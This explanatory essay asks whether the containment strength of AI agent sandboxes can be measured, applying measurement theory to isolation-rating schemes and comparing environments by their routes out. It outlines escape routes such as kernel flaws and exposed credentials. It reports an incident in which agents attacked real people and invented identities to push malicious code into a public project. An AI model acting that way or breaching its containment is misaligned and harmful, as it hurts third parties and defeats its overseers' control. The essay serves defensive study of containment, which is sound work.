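# Can the containment strength of AI agent environments be meaningfully quantified?

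## What do isolation ratings for AI agents rate?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it write and run code, edit files, open web pages and send requests to other services. It often works through many steps with little human checking. The *agent environment* is the machine, files, network connections, tools and credentials (such as passwords and keys) that the agent can use. A *sandbox* is an agent environment built to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. The *containment strength* of an environment is how well it keeps an agent's effects within set bounds against a stated adversary.

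Engineers often express containment strength as an *isolation rating*, a label or number that places an environment, or one of its protections, on a scale from weak to strong. Commonly, a container is rated "moderate" and a virtual machine "strong". More elaborate schemes score several protections separately from 0 to 4. People use these ratings like measurements, to choose between products and to decide which work may run where. Whether the ratings are suitable for these decisions depends on what they rate, and the numbers can make that seem more obvious than it is.

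### Why developers confine agents

Confinement is much older than AI agents. MITRE's *Application Isolation and Sandboxing*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks and defences, defines it as restricting code to a controlled environment so that malicious code cannot affect the rest of the system or network. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of an instructor whose grading script runs a student's program on the instructor's own machine. The program could steal the instructor's private keys, rewrite the tests so that it passes, use so much of the machine that no other grading job can run, or leave something running after the grading ends. Anyone whose agent runs the tests of an unfamiliar code project faces the same risks.

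With agents, it is also uncertain what the model issuing the commands can and will do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its own sandboxing software in 2025. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that evaluators find it hard to predict which tools a model will need, how proficient it will be, and whether it will pursue goals its developers did not intend. At the time, AISI was mainly concerned about agents damaging infrastructure by accident. It was also running more tests that deliberately ask an agent to *escape*, meaning to affect or read something outside the bounds its environment is meant to enforce, and was researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes unprompted. A boundary that reliably prevents accidental damage may do little against an agent determined to escape. Security engineers therefore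 write down a *threat model*, a statement of who or what the environment must withstand and what abilities, resources and time that adversary has.

Confinement limits what an agent can do without changing what it tries to do. In a survey of 39 papers on the subject, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) notes that a perfectly aligned model can still run a dangerous command if nothing around it prevents that, and that an attacker who has hijacked a model gains nothing if the surrounding system blocks the action. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the engineering problem as capping the "blast radius", the damage an agent could do, and treats control over the environment as one way to cap it. The company judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high to release in April 2026.

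### What separates the agent from the host

Most discussion of strong and weak isolation concerns the boundary between the agent and the *host*, the machine on which the agent's environment runs. The core of an operating system is its *kernel*, the program that controls memory, disks and network hardware. Ordinary programs can't access the hardware directly, so they make requests to the kernel, named *system calls*. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything running on it. The common kinds of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls.

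An agent running as an ordinary process has no special boundary. It acts with the permissions of the user who started it, so it can read whatever that user can read. The documentation for Inspect, AISI's testing framework, lists this arrangement as "local", and AISI's *Sandboxing* labels it as no sandbox.

A *container* is a group of processes that the kernel restricts to a separate file tree, process list and network, usually with caps on memory and processor time. Docker is the best-known software for making containers. All the containers on a host share its kernel, so code inside a container may be able to escape by exploiting a kernel flaw it can reach. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* therefore describes containers that run untrusted code as a potential risk to the host kernel.

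gVisor puts a second kernel in between. It is a program that re-implements the Linux kernel's interface in user space, the part of a computer where ordinary programs run without the kernel's privileges. Kubernetes, a project for managing large numbers of containers, tells its users that a container under gVisor never directly touches the host kernel. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* is more guarded: gVisor handles the majority of system calls, which "limits" direct access. The guarded wording is the better guide, because gVisor is itself a program on the host and needs the host's kernel for part of its work.

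A *virtual machine* has its own kernel. A *hypervisor* is software that uses processor support to divide one physical computer into several virtual machines and keep them apart. An agent that took over the kernel inside its virtual machine would still have to get past the hypervisor. Firecracker and Kata Containers use small virtual machines, or microVMs, which simulate few devices and so expose less code to attack. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (Willison, 2026) reports much the same division into containers, user-space kernels and microVMs, based on Luis Cardoso's survey of the available tools. A separate physical computer provides still more isolation because it shares neither kernel nor hypervisor with anything the operator wants to protect. If the operator also disconnects it from every network, its remaining connection to the outside is mostly whatever people carry in and out.

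Most isolation ratings start from this sequence, which looks like a ranking, but knowing which technology an environment uses tells us rather little about how well it contains an agent. The same UT Austin slides call a container "a bundle of mechanisms, not a magic security property" and compare two Docker set-ups. One gives the container access to the host's entire file system, while the other has no network, a read-only file system, no special privileges and a limit of 128 processes. Virtual machines vary in the same way. Docker sells a sandbox that runs each agent in a microVM, and its users choose how the agent receives their project files. According to Docker's documentation, a direct mount leaves no boundary between the agent's edits and the host's file system, so the agent can rewrite the user's work. It cannot do so if the user Instead gives it a private copy of the project or no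 host folder at all.

### The protections a host boundary leaves out

An agent that does not cross the host boundary may still have a network connection, tools that act elsewhere, and credentials that open other systems. Each of these needs its own protection, which may not cover everything a user assumes it does. In Inspect, for example, a setting that cuts a container off from the network applies only to processes inside that container, and AISI warns that a web-search tool running outside it still works. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, makes all calls to model providers from a trusted program outside the sandbox, so the credentials for those calls never enter the environment the agent can access. Similarly, according to a University of Cambridge guide to Docker's microVM sandboxes, when a user signs in to Claude from inside the sandbox, the resulting token stays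 on the host.

An incident in July 2026 showed that an environment can have a strong host boundary while its other protections are weak. AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks in 122 runs, with virtual machines isolating the agents from the rest of its infrastructure. It had deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine,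 and internet access was within the bounds AISI had set, so there was no escape on the definition above. Someone rating only the host boundary would have called these environments strong, which was accurate for that boundary but not for the other protections.

### Ratings in use

AISI's sandboxing protocol, published with its toolkit, divides protections into three axes. The *tooling* axis covers which tools the model may use and whether it may execute code. The *host* axis covers preventing the model from escaping to the host system or compromising it. The *network* axis covers what the model can reach over a network, including the internet. AISI intends the protocol to help evaluators find the appropriate level of sandboxing for each test. It recommends its virtual-machine software for high-risk tests, but leaves the technical lead and a senior person responsible for the work to decide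 case by case. Other schemes are coarser. METR's *Isolation Levels*, for instance, has only "strict" and "standard".

The most fully numerical scheme is *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open framework whose first version covers 26 products and awaits community review. It divides an environment into seven layers: compute isolation (the host boundary), resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. It scores each layer's strength from 0 to 4 and separately scores how finely a user can adjust the control. The full scoring rules, which aliathiullah reproduces in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, define the strength levels as follows.

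| Strength | Defining condition | Example for the host boundary | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing enforces a limit | Ordinary process | Unrestricted access |
| 1, cooperative | The agent's program can ignore or reverse the limit | None listed | Settings that a program may disregard |
| 2, software-enforced | Separate software enforces the limit; the operator can change it from outside | Container | A filter that intercepts and inspects all traffic |
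| 3, kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces the limit, and even the operator cannot loosen it during the session | gVisor, or a container with irreversible system-call filtering | Filtering of addresses by the kernel or hypervisor |
| 4, structural | Processor-level virtualisation or hardware encryption enforces the limit, or the thing to attack is absent | Firecracker, Kata | No network device |

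The taxonomy gives each product a profile, called a fingerprint. Four published fingerprints show why it uses a profile instead of a single grade. E2B is a cloud service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent running on a user's own machine, and nono and Leash are tools that add restrictions around an agent. A dash means the product does not address the layer, and a 0 means it operates there but enforces nothing.

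| Product | Host boundary | Resources | Files | Network | Credentials | Actions | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Claude Code | 3 | – | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| nono | 3 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leash | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

E2B has the strongest host boundary of the four but leaves secrets where the agent can read them. A single overall grade would hide that contrast, while the profile shows it. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* describes a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials as the most common set-up in practice, and as "a false sense of security".

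The individual scores are harder to interpret. Strength deliberately combines three considerations: how robust the enforcement is, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it works regardless of how the confined program behaves. The step from 2 to 3 depends partly on whether the operator can loosen the limit while the agent runs. That matters for security because operators make mistakes, but it is a different question from how hard the agent would have to work to get past the limit. Level 4 also covers both environments that remove an attack surface and environments that only make it small. A machine without a network device gives the agent no network to attack, but a microVM still has a hypervisor, and the rules themselves describe the host boundary by the size of the attack surface that agent and host share.

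The scores also describe products more than the environments people run. Where a product has several modes, the scorer rates the strongest and notes the weakest. Where a protection exists but is off by default, the fingerprint shows the score with it switched on. The rules treat scores of 3 and above as architectural claims that ideally need hands-on verification, and grade the evidence for each product from "inferred" up to "verified". A companion program can supply verification by probing an environment from the inside, but it mistakes some virtual machines for ordinary processes and gives them a 0. The same host boundary could then get a 4 from its documentation and a 0 from the probe. The rules list this shortcoming, and it is presumably fixable, but it shows that the probe identifies a technology rather than measuring how well that technology contains an agent.

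### Technology, difficulty and harm

A reader who sees a 4 for the host boundary can take it to mean any of three things.

An isolation rating may name the kind of technology that separates an agent from its host. The scoring procedure supports this reading best. The scorer identifies the mechanism a product uses, looks it up in a table and applies a few caps, and two careful people with access to the source code should mostly agree. The rating is then a useful classification, in which a 4 means that the product uses processor-level virtualisation or something the taxonomy places at the same level.

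A rating may instead describe how difficult an escape would be. The taxonomy introduces its strength score this way, with the question "how hard is it to bypass?" Difficulty depends on the adversary's skill, time and budget, and on the condition of the particular software, so it can change while the technology stays the same. Rashidi cites a flaw in runc, a program that runs many of the world's containers, that let a specially crafted container reach the host's files. Runc's developers have since fixed the flaw, but the table gives containers a 2 whether or not the host has the fix. Inspect's automatic checks have the same limitation. They confirm that Docker supports the features Inspect needs, but AISI cautions users that they do not confirm that security updates have been installed. The research literature also offers little basis for assigning a difficulty to each technology. Rashidi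 found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on a shared benchmark.

The third reading is that a 4 means a low chance of harm. But harm depends on what the agent can reach, what it tries to do and who notices in time, and the host boundary controls only part of what the agent can reach. AISI's virtual machines were not breached, yet the agents inside them targeted strangers on the internet. An agent in an ordinary container rates only a 2 for its host boundary, but it has few opportunities to hurt anyone if the container runs on a spare computer with no network and nothing valuable on the disk. Harm can also occur without an adversary. In one paper from Rashidi's survey, agents took benign actions that nobody had asked for at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions, and an agent can do that without exceeding its permissions.

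The taxonomy's profile helps readers avoid the crudest version of this last mistake, because it shows the open network next to the strong host boundary. But the taxonomy also has rules for converting the layer scores into a verdict on each of seven threats. Data theft, for example, counts as "addressed" once files, network and credentials all score at least 2. The scores describe technology, while the verdict is a claim about protection from harm, and the only link between them is a threshold that the author chose. That threshold may be sensible, but the published rules give no rate of successful theft above or below it.

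People want to use isolation ratings for comparison, aggregation and risk decisions. *Comparison*, the most basic use, means saying that one environment is stronger than another, and it needs numbers that at least put environments in the right order. The taxonomy promises "apples to apples" comparison because it scores every product on the same dimensions. *Aggregation* means combining several ratings into one, and it needs some relation between a 3 on one layer and a 3 on another. When a user stacks two products, the taxonomy keeps the higher score at each layer, so E2B together with a policy tool named Warden scores 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2. *Risk decisions* need a link from the score to the difficulty of escape or the chance of harm. The rules in aliathiullah's copy require a 4 on the host boundary for untrusted code and accept a 2 or 3 for code that the user has reviewed, and AISI's engineering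 playbook for other evaluators refers to "matching containment to the risk of the work".

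## When does a number count as a measurement?

Numbers have more structure than most of the things people assign them to. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that 60 is twice 30, but an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the scale's zero is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. The same issue arises with isolation ratings. The number 4 is greater than 3, is twice 2, and is as far from 3 as 2 is from 1. When a scorer gives a microVM a 4 for its host boundary, all of these relations might correspond to facts about the environment, or only the first might, or none.

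Measurement theory is the study of which numbers count as measurements. Its most influential version, the *representational theory*, grew out of the philosopher Patrick Suppes's work in the 1950s. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set it out at length in *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume appeared in 1971. Representational theorists start from observable comparisons, then ask whether numbers can be assigned in a way that matches them, and only then turn to scoring rules.

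### From comparisons to numbers

Suppose a team wants to measure the containment strength of a few environments against one fixed threat model, in which the same agent, with the same tools and the same amount of time, tries to escape from each. Suppose too that the team has a sound way to tell which of any two environments contains the agent better. This is a strong assumption, but it lets us begin to apply measurement theory.

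Write a ≿ b for "environment a is at least as strong as environment b". To measure strength is to find a rule f that gives every environment a number in such a way that

f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≿ b.

Two environments that contain the agent equally well get the same number. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) divides the analysis of any such procedure for assigning numbers into two problems, and every scale needs a theorem for each. The *representation* problem is to prove that a suitable function f from environments to numbers exists, given what the team has observed. The *uniqueness* problem is to work out how much freedom the team still has in choosing the numbers.

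For a plain ranking, the representation theorem requires comparisons to be *complete* and *transitive*. Complete means that for any two environments, a ≿ b or b ≿ a, or both. Transitive means that if a ≿ b and b ≿ c, then a ≿ c. Luce and Suppes's *Representational Measurement Theory* calls a relation that meets both conditions a weak order.

For a finite collection of environments, the proof is short. We number each environment by counting how many environments it is at least as strong as, including itself. If a ≿ b, then by transitivity a is at least as strong as every environment in b's count, so a's number is at least as high as b's. If a is not at least as strong as b, then by completeness b ≿ a, so b's count includes every environment in a's. It also includes b itself, which a's count does not, so b's number is higher. Therefore a ≿ b exactly when a's number is at least as high as b's.

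Any numbering requires these conditions. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, then f(a) would have to be greater than itself. And if the team can't say which of two environments is stronger, perhaps because one has the better host boundary and the other the better network controls, any numbering would still rank one above the other or make them equal, a judgment the team never made.

The counts are only one possible choice of numbers. If they are 1, 2, 3 and 4, then 1, 2, 3 and 100 would represent the same comparisons equally well. A scale whose numbers can be replaced by any others in the same order is an *ordinal scale*.

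### What equal steps and a true zero require

To say that one improvement is as large as another, the team needs to have compared improvements. Its basic observations are then about pairs: the step from b up to a is at least as large as the step from d up to c. The numbers must satisfy

f(a) − f(b) ≥ f(c) − f(d) exactly when the first step is at least as large as the second.

This is harder to achieve because the ordering of steps must itself be complete and transitive, and consecutive steps must combine consistently. Luce and Suppes give the key condition. If the step from z to y is at least as large as the step from z′ to y′, and the step from y to x is at least as large as the step from y′ to x′, then the whole step from z to x must be at least as large as the step from z′ to x′. Some further technical conditions ensure that there are enough environments to compare steps finely. With all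 these conditions met, the only way to change the numbers and still represent the comparisons is to multiply every number by a positive constant and add another constant. The result is an *interval scale*. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is this kind of change, since it multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32.

A short list of environments would not fix the numbers so tightly. If there were only three, and the step from the weakest to the middle one were larger than the step from the middle one to the strongest, the numbers 0, 2 and 3 would fit. So would 0, 5 and 6, but multiplying and shifting cannot turn one list into the other. Luce and Suppes note that there is generally no simple description of the numberings that fit a finite set of ordered differences. Practical measurement usually depends on well-defined units, such as the evenly spaced marks on a ruler. Nobody has proposed an evenly spaced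 set of reference sandboxes, and it isn't obvious what one would look like.

The team could ask security engineers which of two upgrades adds more protection. If the answers met all the conditions, they would support an interval scale, but only of the engineers' opinions. Evidence from the environments themselves would be needed to determine whether they become harder for agents to escape in the same proportions.

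To say that one environment is twice as strong as another takes more still. The classical route is a way of joining two objects to make a third, such as laying rods end to end or heaping weights on one pan of a balance. Write a ∘ b for the joined object. The numbers must then add:

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b).

For this to work, the order and grouping in which we join objects must not matter. Joining the same object to both sides of a comparison must leave the comparison unchanged. Joining an object to a copy of itself must produce more than the object alone, and enough copies of a small object must match any large one. We are then free to choose only the unit. If f and f* are two numberings that both work, n copies of an object a receive n × f(a) on one and n × f*(a) on the other, so the ratio between the two numberings is the same for every n. Changing from one to the other means multiplying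 by a constant, as in changing inches to centimetres, and a scale with this property is called a *ratio scale*.

Rods pass all of these tests. The natural counterpart to joining rods is nesting one environment inside another, but it is doubtful that nesting meets the requirement about copies. A container inside a second container on the same host still depends on the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw might defeat both, and the pair may be no stronger than one container alone. Under *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*'s rule for stacked products, a 3 joined to a 3 likewise gives a 3, whereas on an additive scale only zero is unchanged when added to itself. This counts against nesting as a basis for a ratio scale, but not against every basis, because theorists have since found methods that need no joining, such as conjoint measurement, which works from the joint effect of two factors.

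### Scale types and the test of meaningfulness

The names for these scales come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science had asked a committee of physicists and psychologists whether human sensation could be measured, and after seven years its 19 members still disagreed. One member held that any quantitative law about sensation was meaningless until someone defined what it meant to add sensations together. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement is the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, and that different rules produce different scales. He identified four types by asking which renumberings leave a scale as useful as before, and later added a fifth, the absolute scale.

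| Scale | What someone must be able to observe | Permitted renumbering | Familiar example | Claim about environments it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are of the same kind | Any exchange of labels | Numbers on football shirts | These two products use the same kind of boundary |
| Ordinal | Which of two things has more | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | This environment is stronger than that one |
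| Interval | Which differences are equal | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | Degrees Celsius | This upgrade adds as much strength as that one |
| Ratio | Which ratios are equal | Multiply by a positive constant | Kilograms, seconds | This environment is twice as strong as that one |
| Absolute | How many separate things there are | None | Counting | Agents escaped three times |

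A rating that only names the technology an environment uses is on a nominal scale. The scorer could replace 2, 3 and 4 with "container", "gVisor" and "microVM" without losing any information. Using the same rating to describe how difficult an escape would be requires at least an ordinal scale, which must be supported by observations that higher-rated environments are harder to escape.

Measurement theory also uses permitted renumberings of a scale to test individual claims, calling a statement *meaningful* if none of them changes its truth. Suppes and Zinnes observed that "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear empirical meaning until someone supplies the unit, whereas "the ratio of Stendhal's weight to Jane Austen's was 1.42" needs no unit, because the ratio is the same in pounds and kilograms. The ratio of today's maximum temperature to yesterday's, however, changes between Celsius and Fahrenheit.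 A statement can be meaningful in this technical sense and still be false, as "ordinary processes contain agents better than microVMs do" is on any sensible ordinal scale.

In symbols, the claim that going from level 1 to level 2 helps as much as going from level 3 to level 4 is f(level 2) − f(level 1) = f(level 4) − f(level 3). If the team has established only that each level is stronger than the one below, all three of the following numberings fully represent its findings.

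| | Numbering A | Numbering B | Numbering C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Level 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from level 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Gain from level 3 to 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No, the upper step is larger | No, the lower step is larger |

The environments are the same in both columns. The claim looks true in numbering A because someone chose consecutive whole numbers, a convenient choice that most people would make without thinking. A buyer who pays for the upgrade from 3 to 4 because of that equality is relying on how people habitually number things.

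If the team had also ranked the steps between levels by size, well enough to establish an interval scale, the truth of the claim would not depend on the choice of numbers. Multiplying every score by a positive number r and adding s multiplies each gain by r, so equal gains stay equal. "Level 4 is twice as strong as level 2" would still fail, because adding 10 to every score changes 4 and 2 to 14 and 12.

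The taxonomy's lowest score does not remove this difficulty. A strength of 0 means that nothing enforces a limit, which sounds like a true zero, but a true zero does not fix the spacing of the scores above it. Replacing the scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 with 0, 1, 5, 6, 100 would preserve the order of the environments and leave the unprotected ones at 0, but it would change every ratio between the scores of the protected ones.

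Some uses of ordinal numbers remain valid when the scores are renumbered in a way that preserves their order. If a rule requires at least a 3 for some kind of work, the same environments still pass, because the threshold is renumbered along with the scores. The median also stays at the same level. But comparisons of averages can change, and Luce and Suppes give a small example in which a permitted renumbering reverses which of two groups has the higher mean.

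An ordinal rating also doesn't rule out a better scale for the same property. Mineralogists traditionally ranked hardness by seeing which minerals scratch which. The resulting Mohs scale runs from 1 to 10, but the size of the gaps between its numbers has no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* points out that the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods of testing hardness allow ratio scales. The type of scale therefore depends on the procedure as well as the property, so the weakness of today's isolation ratings doesn't prove that containment strength can't be measured.

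### Football numbers and raffle tickets

Stevens also listed which statistics suit each scale, and some textbook writers turned the list into prohibitions. The best-known protest is a story, Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. In it, a retired professor who used to forbid students to average ordinal test scores sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen buy 1,600 and complain that their numbers are too low. A statistician calculates that the numbers originally put in the machine had a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. The statistician divides the difference by the standard deviation, multiplies by the square root of 1,600, and gets 10. A random sample from any distribution would produce a value that large less than one time in a hundred, so somebody has probably tampered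 with the machine. The professor objects that nobody may add or multiply football numbers because they are only labels. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

The conclusion about the machine is sensible, and critics of Stevens have cited the story ever since. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, found a flawed hidden premise in this criticism. The shirt numbers label players, but the statistician's conclusion is about how far the machine is biased towards low numbers, and the sizes of the numbers matter for that. Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that this bias lies on an interval scale, so the story illustrates Stevens's rule instead of refuting it.

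Their reply seems right, and it shows that arithmetic on isolation ratings can be harmless when it is used to compare scorers. If vendors rate their own products an average of a full point higher than an independent scorer does, that is good evidence that the vendors score generously. It doesn't establish that the products are one unit weaker than the vendors claim, because nobody has shown that containment strength has such a unit.

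Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue more broadly that scale type is not a fixed attribute of data. Their example is a raffle at a reception they attended, where guests received consecutively numbered tickets at the door and ticket 126 won. One guest compared 126 with her own ticket to see whether she had won, which treats the number as a label. She then looked around and remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. One of the two statisticians, holding ticket 56, saw that he had arrived too early to win. If he had known how regularly guests arrived, he could have estimated how much too early. The same number served on every type of scale, depending on the question and on what else the person knew. They conclude that statistical software will hide patterns a scientist ought to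 see if it refuses to run a test because of a variable's declared type.

They also object that the categories are too strict for real data. A slightly miscalibrated instrument does not produce a perfect interval scale, but treating its readings as only a ranking would discard most of the information. Stevens had already partly conceded this. He thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, means and standard deviations should not be computed on them, but that doing so had "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results. He added that the error depends on how unequal the intervals are.

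This pragmatic defence is fair, and it could in principle justify a numerical isolation rating. If each extra point had gone along with a roughly steady fall in successful escapes across many products and agents, treating the points as equal steps would be a reasonable approximation, even if they didn't satisfy the axioms. But that has to be checked against outcomes, as psychologists can do when they average ordinal test scores and test whether the averages predict anything. Isolation ratings come without escape rates, so they don't yet have this kind of support.

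Measurement theorists did not accept that approximation solves the problem. In a passage that Velleman and Wilkinson quote, Luce argues that if a permitted renumbering changes the interpretation of a statistic, the substantive conclusions depend on an arbitrary choice. Velleman and Wilkinson also keep scale types, but they want analysts to explore the data freely first and, once they reach a conclusion, check whether the data can reasonably be expected to have the kind of scale it requires. The disagreement is therefore largely about when to check. Someone searching a table of ratings for patterns can wait, but a vendor who prints "twice the isolation" on a product page has already reached a conclusion and should check the scale now.

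### Whether containment strength is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell finds Stevens far too lax, whereas Velleman and Wilkinson find him too strict. On Stevens's definition, any consistent rule for assigning numerals produces a measurement of some kind, so almost any scoring rubric qualifies. Michell holds that a measurement is an estimate of the ratio between quantities that exist whether or not anyone measures them. On his view, the claim that intelligence has this kind of structure is an empirical hypothesis that might be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michell charges that psychologists who build tests have made no serious attempt to check it, and that a loose definition of measurement has disguised this neglect.

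Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied that statistical models of test answers do put the hypothesis at risk. A simple one is the Rasch model, which relates a student's chance p of answering a question correctly to the student's ability and the question's difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If the model fits the answers, differences in difficulty have an empirical meaning, because a given difference changes the odds by the same factor for every student.

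The analogous hypothesis for containment puts agents in place of students and environments in place of questions, and counts an escape as a success. Suppose environment B is stronger than environment A by 2.2 units, which multiplies the odds against escape by about nine. An agent that escapes from A in half of its attempts should then escape from B in about 10% of them, and a more capable agent that escapes from A in 90% of attempts should escape from B in about half. Tests could show that this is false. For example, the more capable agent might know of one flaw that lets it out of both environments, and so escape from them equally often. No single number would then describe the gap between A and B, and the assumption of a common scale for all agents would fail. Even if the results fit the model, that would not be enough to show that the scale measures containment strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia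 of Philosophy notes that, for questionnaires, agreement between a model and the answers does not yet establish which property the answers reflect.

Michell's point about evidence holds even if one rejects his metaphysics of numbers. Someone writing a rubric can score containers 2 and microVMs 4, but cannot decide whether the difference in containment strength between them is as large as some other difference, just as thermometer makers could not decide how much heat it takes to boil water.

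### Readings and results

Representational theory starts from comparisons that have already come out cleanly, so it leaves out much of what people do when they measure, such as calibrating instruments and handling errors. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) surveys work by philosophers who study actual measuring practice and how it depends on theoretical models. They distinguish an instrument's reading, such as the position of a pointer, from a measurement result, which is a claim about the object and normally includes an estimate of uncertainty, such as "The mass of this object is 20 ± 1 grams, with a probability of 68%." Getting from the reading to the result requires a model of the object, the instrument and the surroundings, and a different model can turn the same reading into a different result.

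A test of a sandbox fits this description well. "The agent did not escape in 50 attempts" is a reading. Inferring containment strength from it requires assumptions about how capable the agent was, whether it was really trying to escape, and whether the tested configuration matches the one in use. Supporters of the model-based view also want different instruments to give consistent results, since otherwise the number may be an artefact of one of them. Isolation ratings can disagree in this way. The virtual machine discussed earlier could score 4 from its documentation and 0 from the taxonomy's probe. Both scores use the same scale, and a theorem about scales would not have revealed the error.

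Real comparisons are also less tidy than the axioms. A test may be unable to separate environment A from B, or B from C, yet still separate A from C. "Equally strong, as far as we can tell" is then not transitive, even if the underlying strengths are well ordered. Anyone who applies the representational conditions to test data has to allow for this, because applying them strictly would rule out every scale.

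The history of temperature gives some reason for optimism. People could sort things roughly into hotter and colder long before anyone had a thermometer. In the philosopher Hasok Chang's account, early instruments refined that ordering, which helped investigators improve their theories and then build better instruments. They could start measuring temperature before they had a finished concept of it. The concept of containment strength might sharpen in the same way. It might also resemble poverty, which Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt count among the concepts that have too many sides to fit on a single metric without loss, and that need several indices or a different measure for each purpose. The seven-layer fingerprint is already a step away from a single metric.

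Representational theory is still disputed. Rizza (2025) complains that recent evaluations, including Tal's, have cut the theory off from the scientific work that motivated it. For isolation ratings, the model-based account mostly concerns how a tester gets from test results to a credible number, while the representational account mostly concerns what anyone may then infer from that number.

### What survives the dispute

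Lord's story and the raffle ticket show that the scale type assigned to a column of data does not settle which calculations are allowed. The test of meaningfulness is still useful for checking conclusions. If a claim about two environments changes from true to false when one acceptable numbering is swapped for another, the claim depends on the choice of numbering. Michell's demand also still applies, at least in a modest form. Anyone who claims that the numbers give more than a ranking has to point to an observation that could have come out otherwise.

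By that standard, claims about the size of the gaps between isolation ratings currently have no support, because nobody has ordered the gaps by anything except judgement. Claims about which environment is stronger are better supported, but still not securely. The order of the numbers 0 to 4 is always complete and transitive, so a rubric that rates kernel-enforced limits above software-enforced ones will always produce a consistent ranking, whether or not the environments would fall into that order, or any single order, when an agent tries to escape them.

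## Can agent environments be ranked from weaker to stronger?

Finding out whether agent environments have a natural order requires comparing them without first assigning scores. The most reliable way to do this is to compare the ways an agent could escape each one.

### Comparing routes out

Take two environments that should enforce the same bounds, and call any means by which an agent could cross those bounds a *route out*. Environment A is at least as strong as environment B if every route out of A is also open in B. With R(A) for the set of routes out of A,

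A ≿ B exactly when R(A) ⊆ R(B).

Rowe, Guttman and Liskov proposed a test for comparing security protocols, the rules computers follow when they exchange messages to prove their identities and protect secrets, in *Measuring Protocol Strength with Security Goals*. One system is at least as secure as another if and only if every attack that succeeds against the first also succeeds against the second. The test is appealing because nobody has to weigh one attack against another. If environment A is at least as secure as environment B by this test, moving an agent from B to A may block some attacks and allows no new ones.

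The relation is transitive, because if A's routes all lie within B's and B's all lie within C's, then A's all lie within C's. Two environments that are each at least as strong as the other have exactly the same routes and count as equal. Mathematicians call this kind of relation a *partial order*. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked, and such pairs are easy to find among agent environments.

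Suppose the bounds forbid the agent to affect either the host or anyone else's computer. From a virtual machine with open internet access, the agent can attack a stranger's server directly, which it can't do from a container with no network. From the container, it might take over the host through a flaw in the kernel that the container and host share. The virtual machine has its own kernel, which closes that route. Each environment has a route that the other lacks, so neither is at least as strong as the other.

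The two environments aren't equal either. If they were, any small improvement to the virtual machine would make it the stronger one. Blocking one website is a small improvement, but it still doesn't make the virtual machine the stronger one, because the agent can attack every other site.

Rowe and colleagues expected this to be the normal case. They think systems can only very rarely be ranked in a single order, and that any metric that forces them into one is very likely to get some comparisons wrong. Their example is counting lines of code. Shorter programs tend to have fewer bugs, but a given short program may well be less secure than a longer one. *Discovering, quantifying, and displaying attacks* (2016) likewise suggests that cryptography and physical security might be incomparable as protections.

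The test is stricter than most engineers would want, because it leaves a virtual machine and a container incomparable even when both are disconnected from the network. A flaw in the hypervisor is a route out of the virtual machine but not out of the container, which has no hypervisor. The usual view is that the virtual machine is stronger, and in the UT Austin slides it is the "strongest rung" of a ladder.

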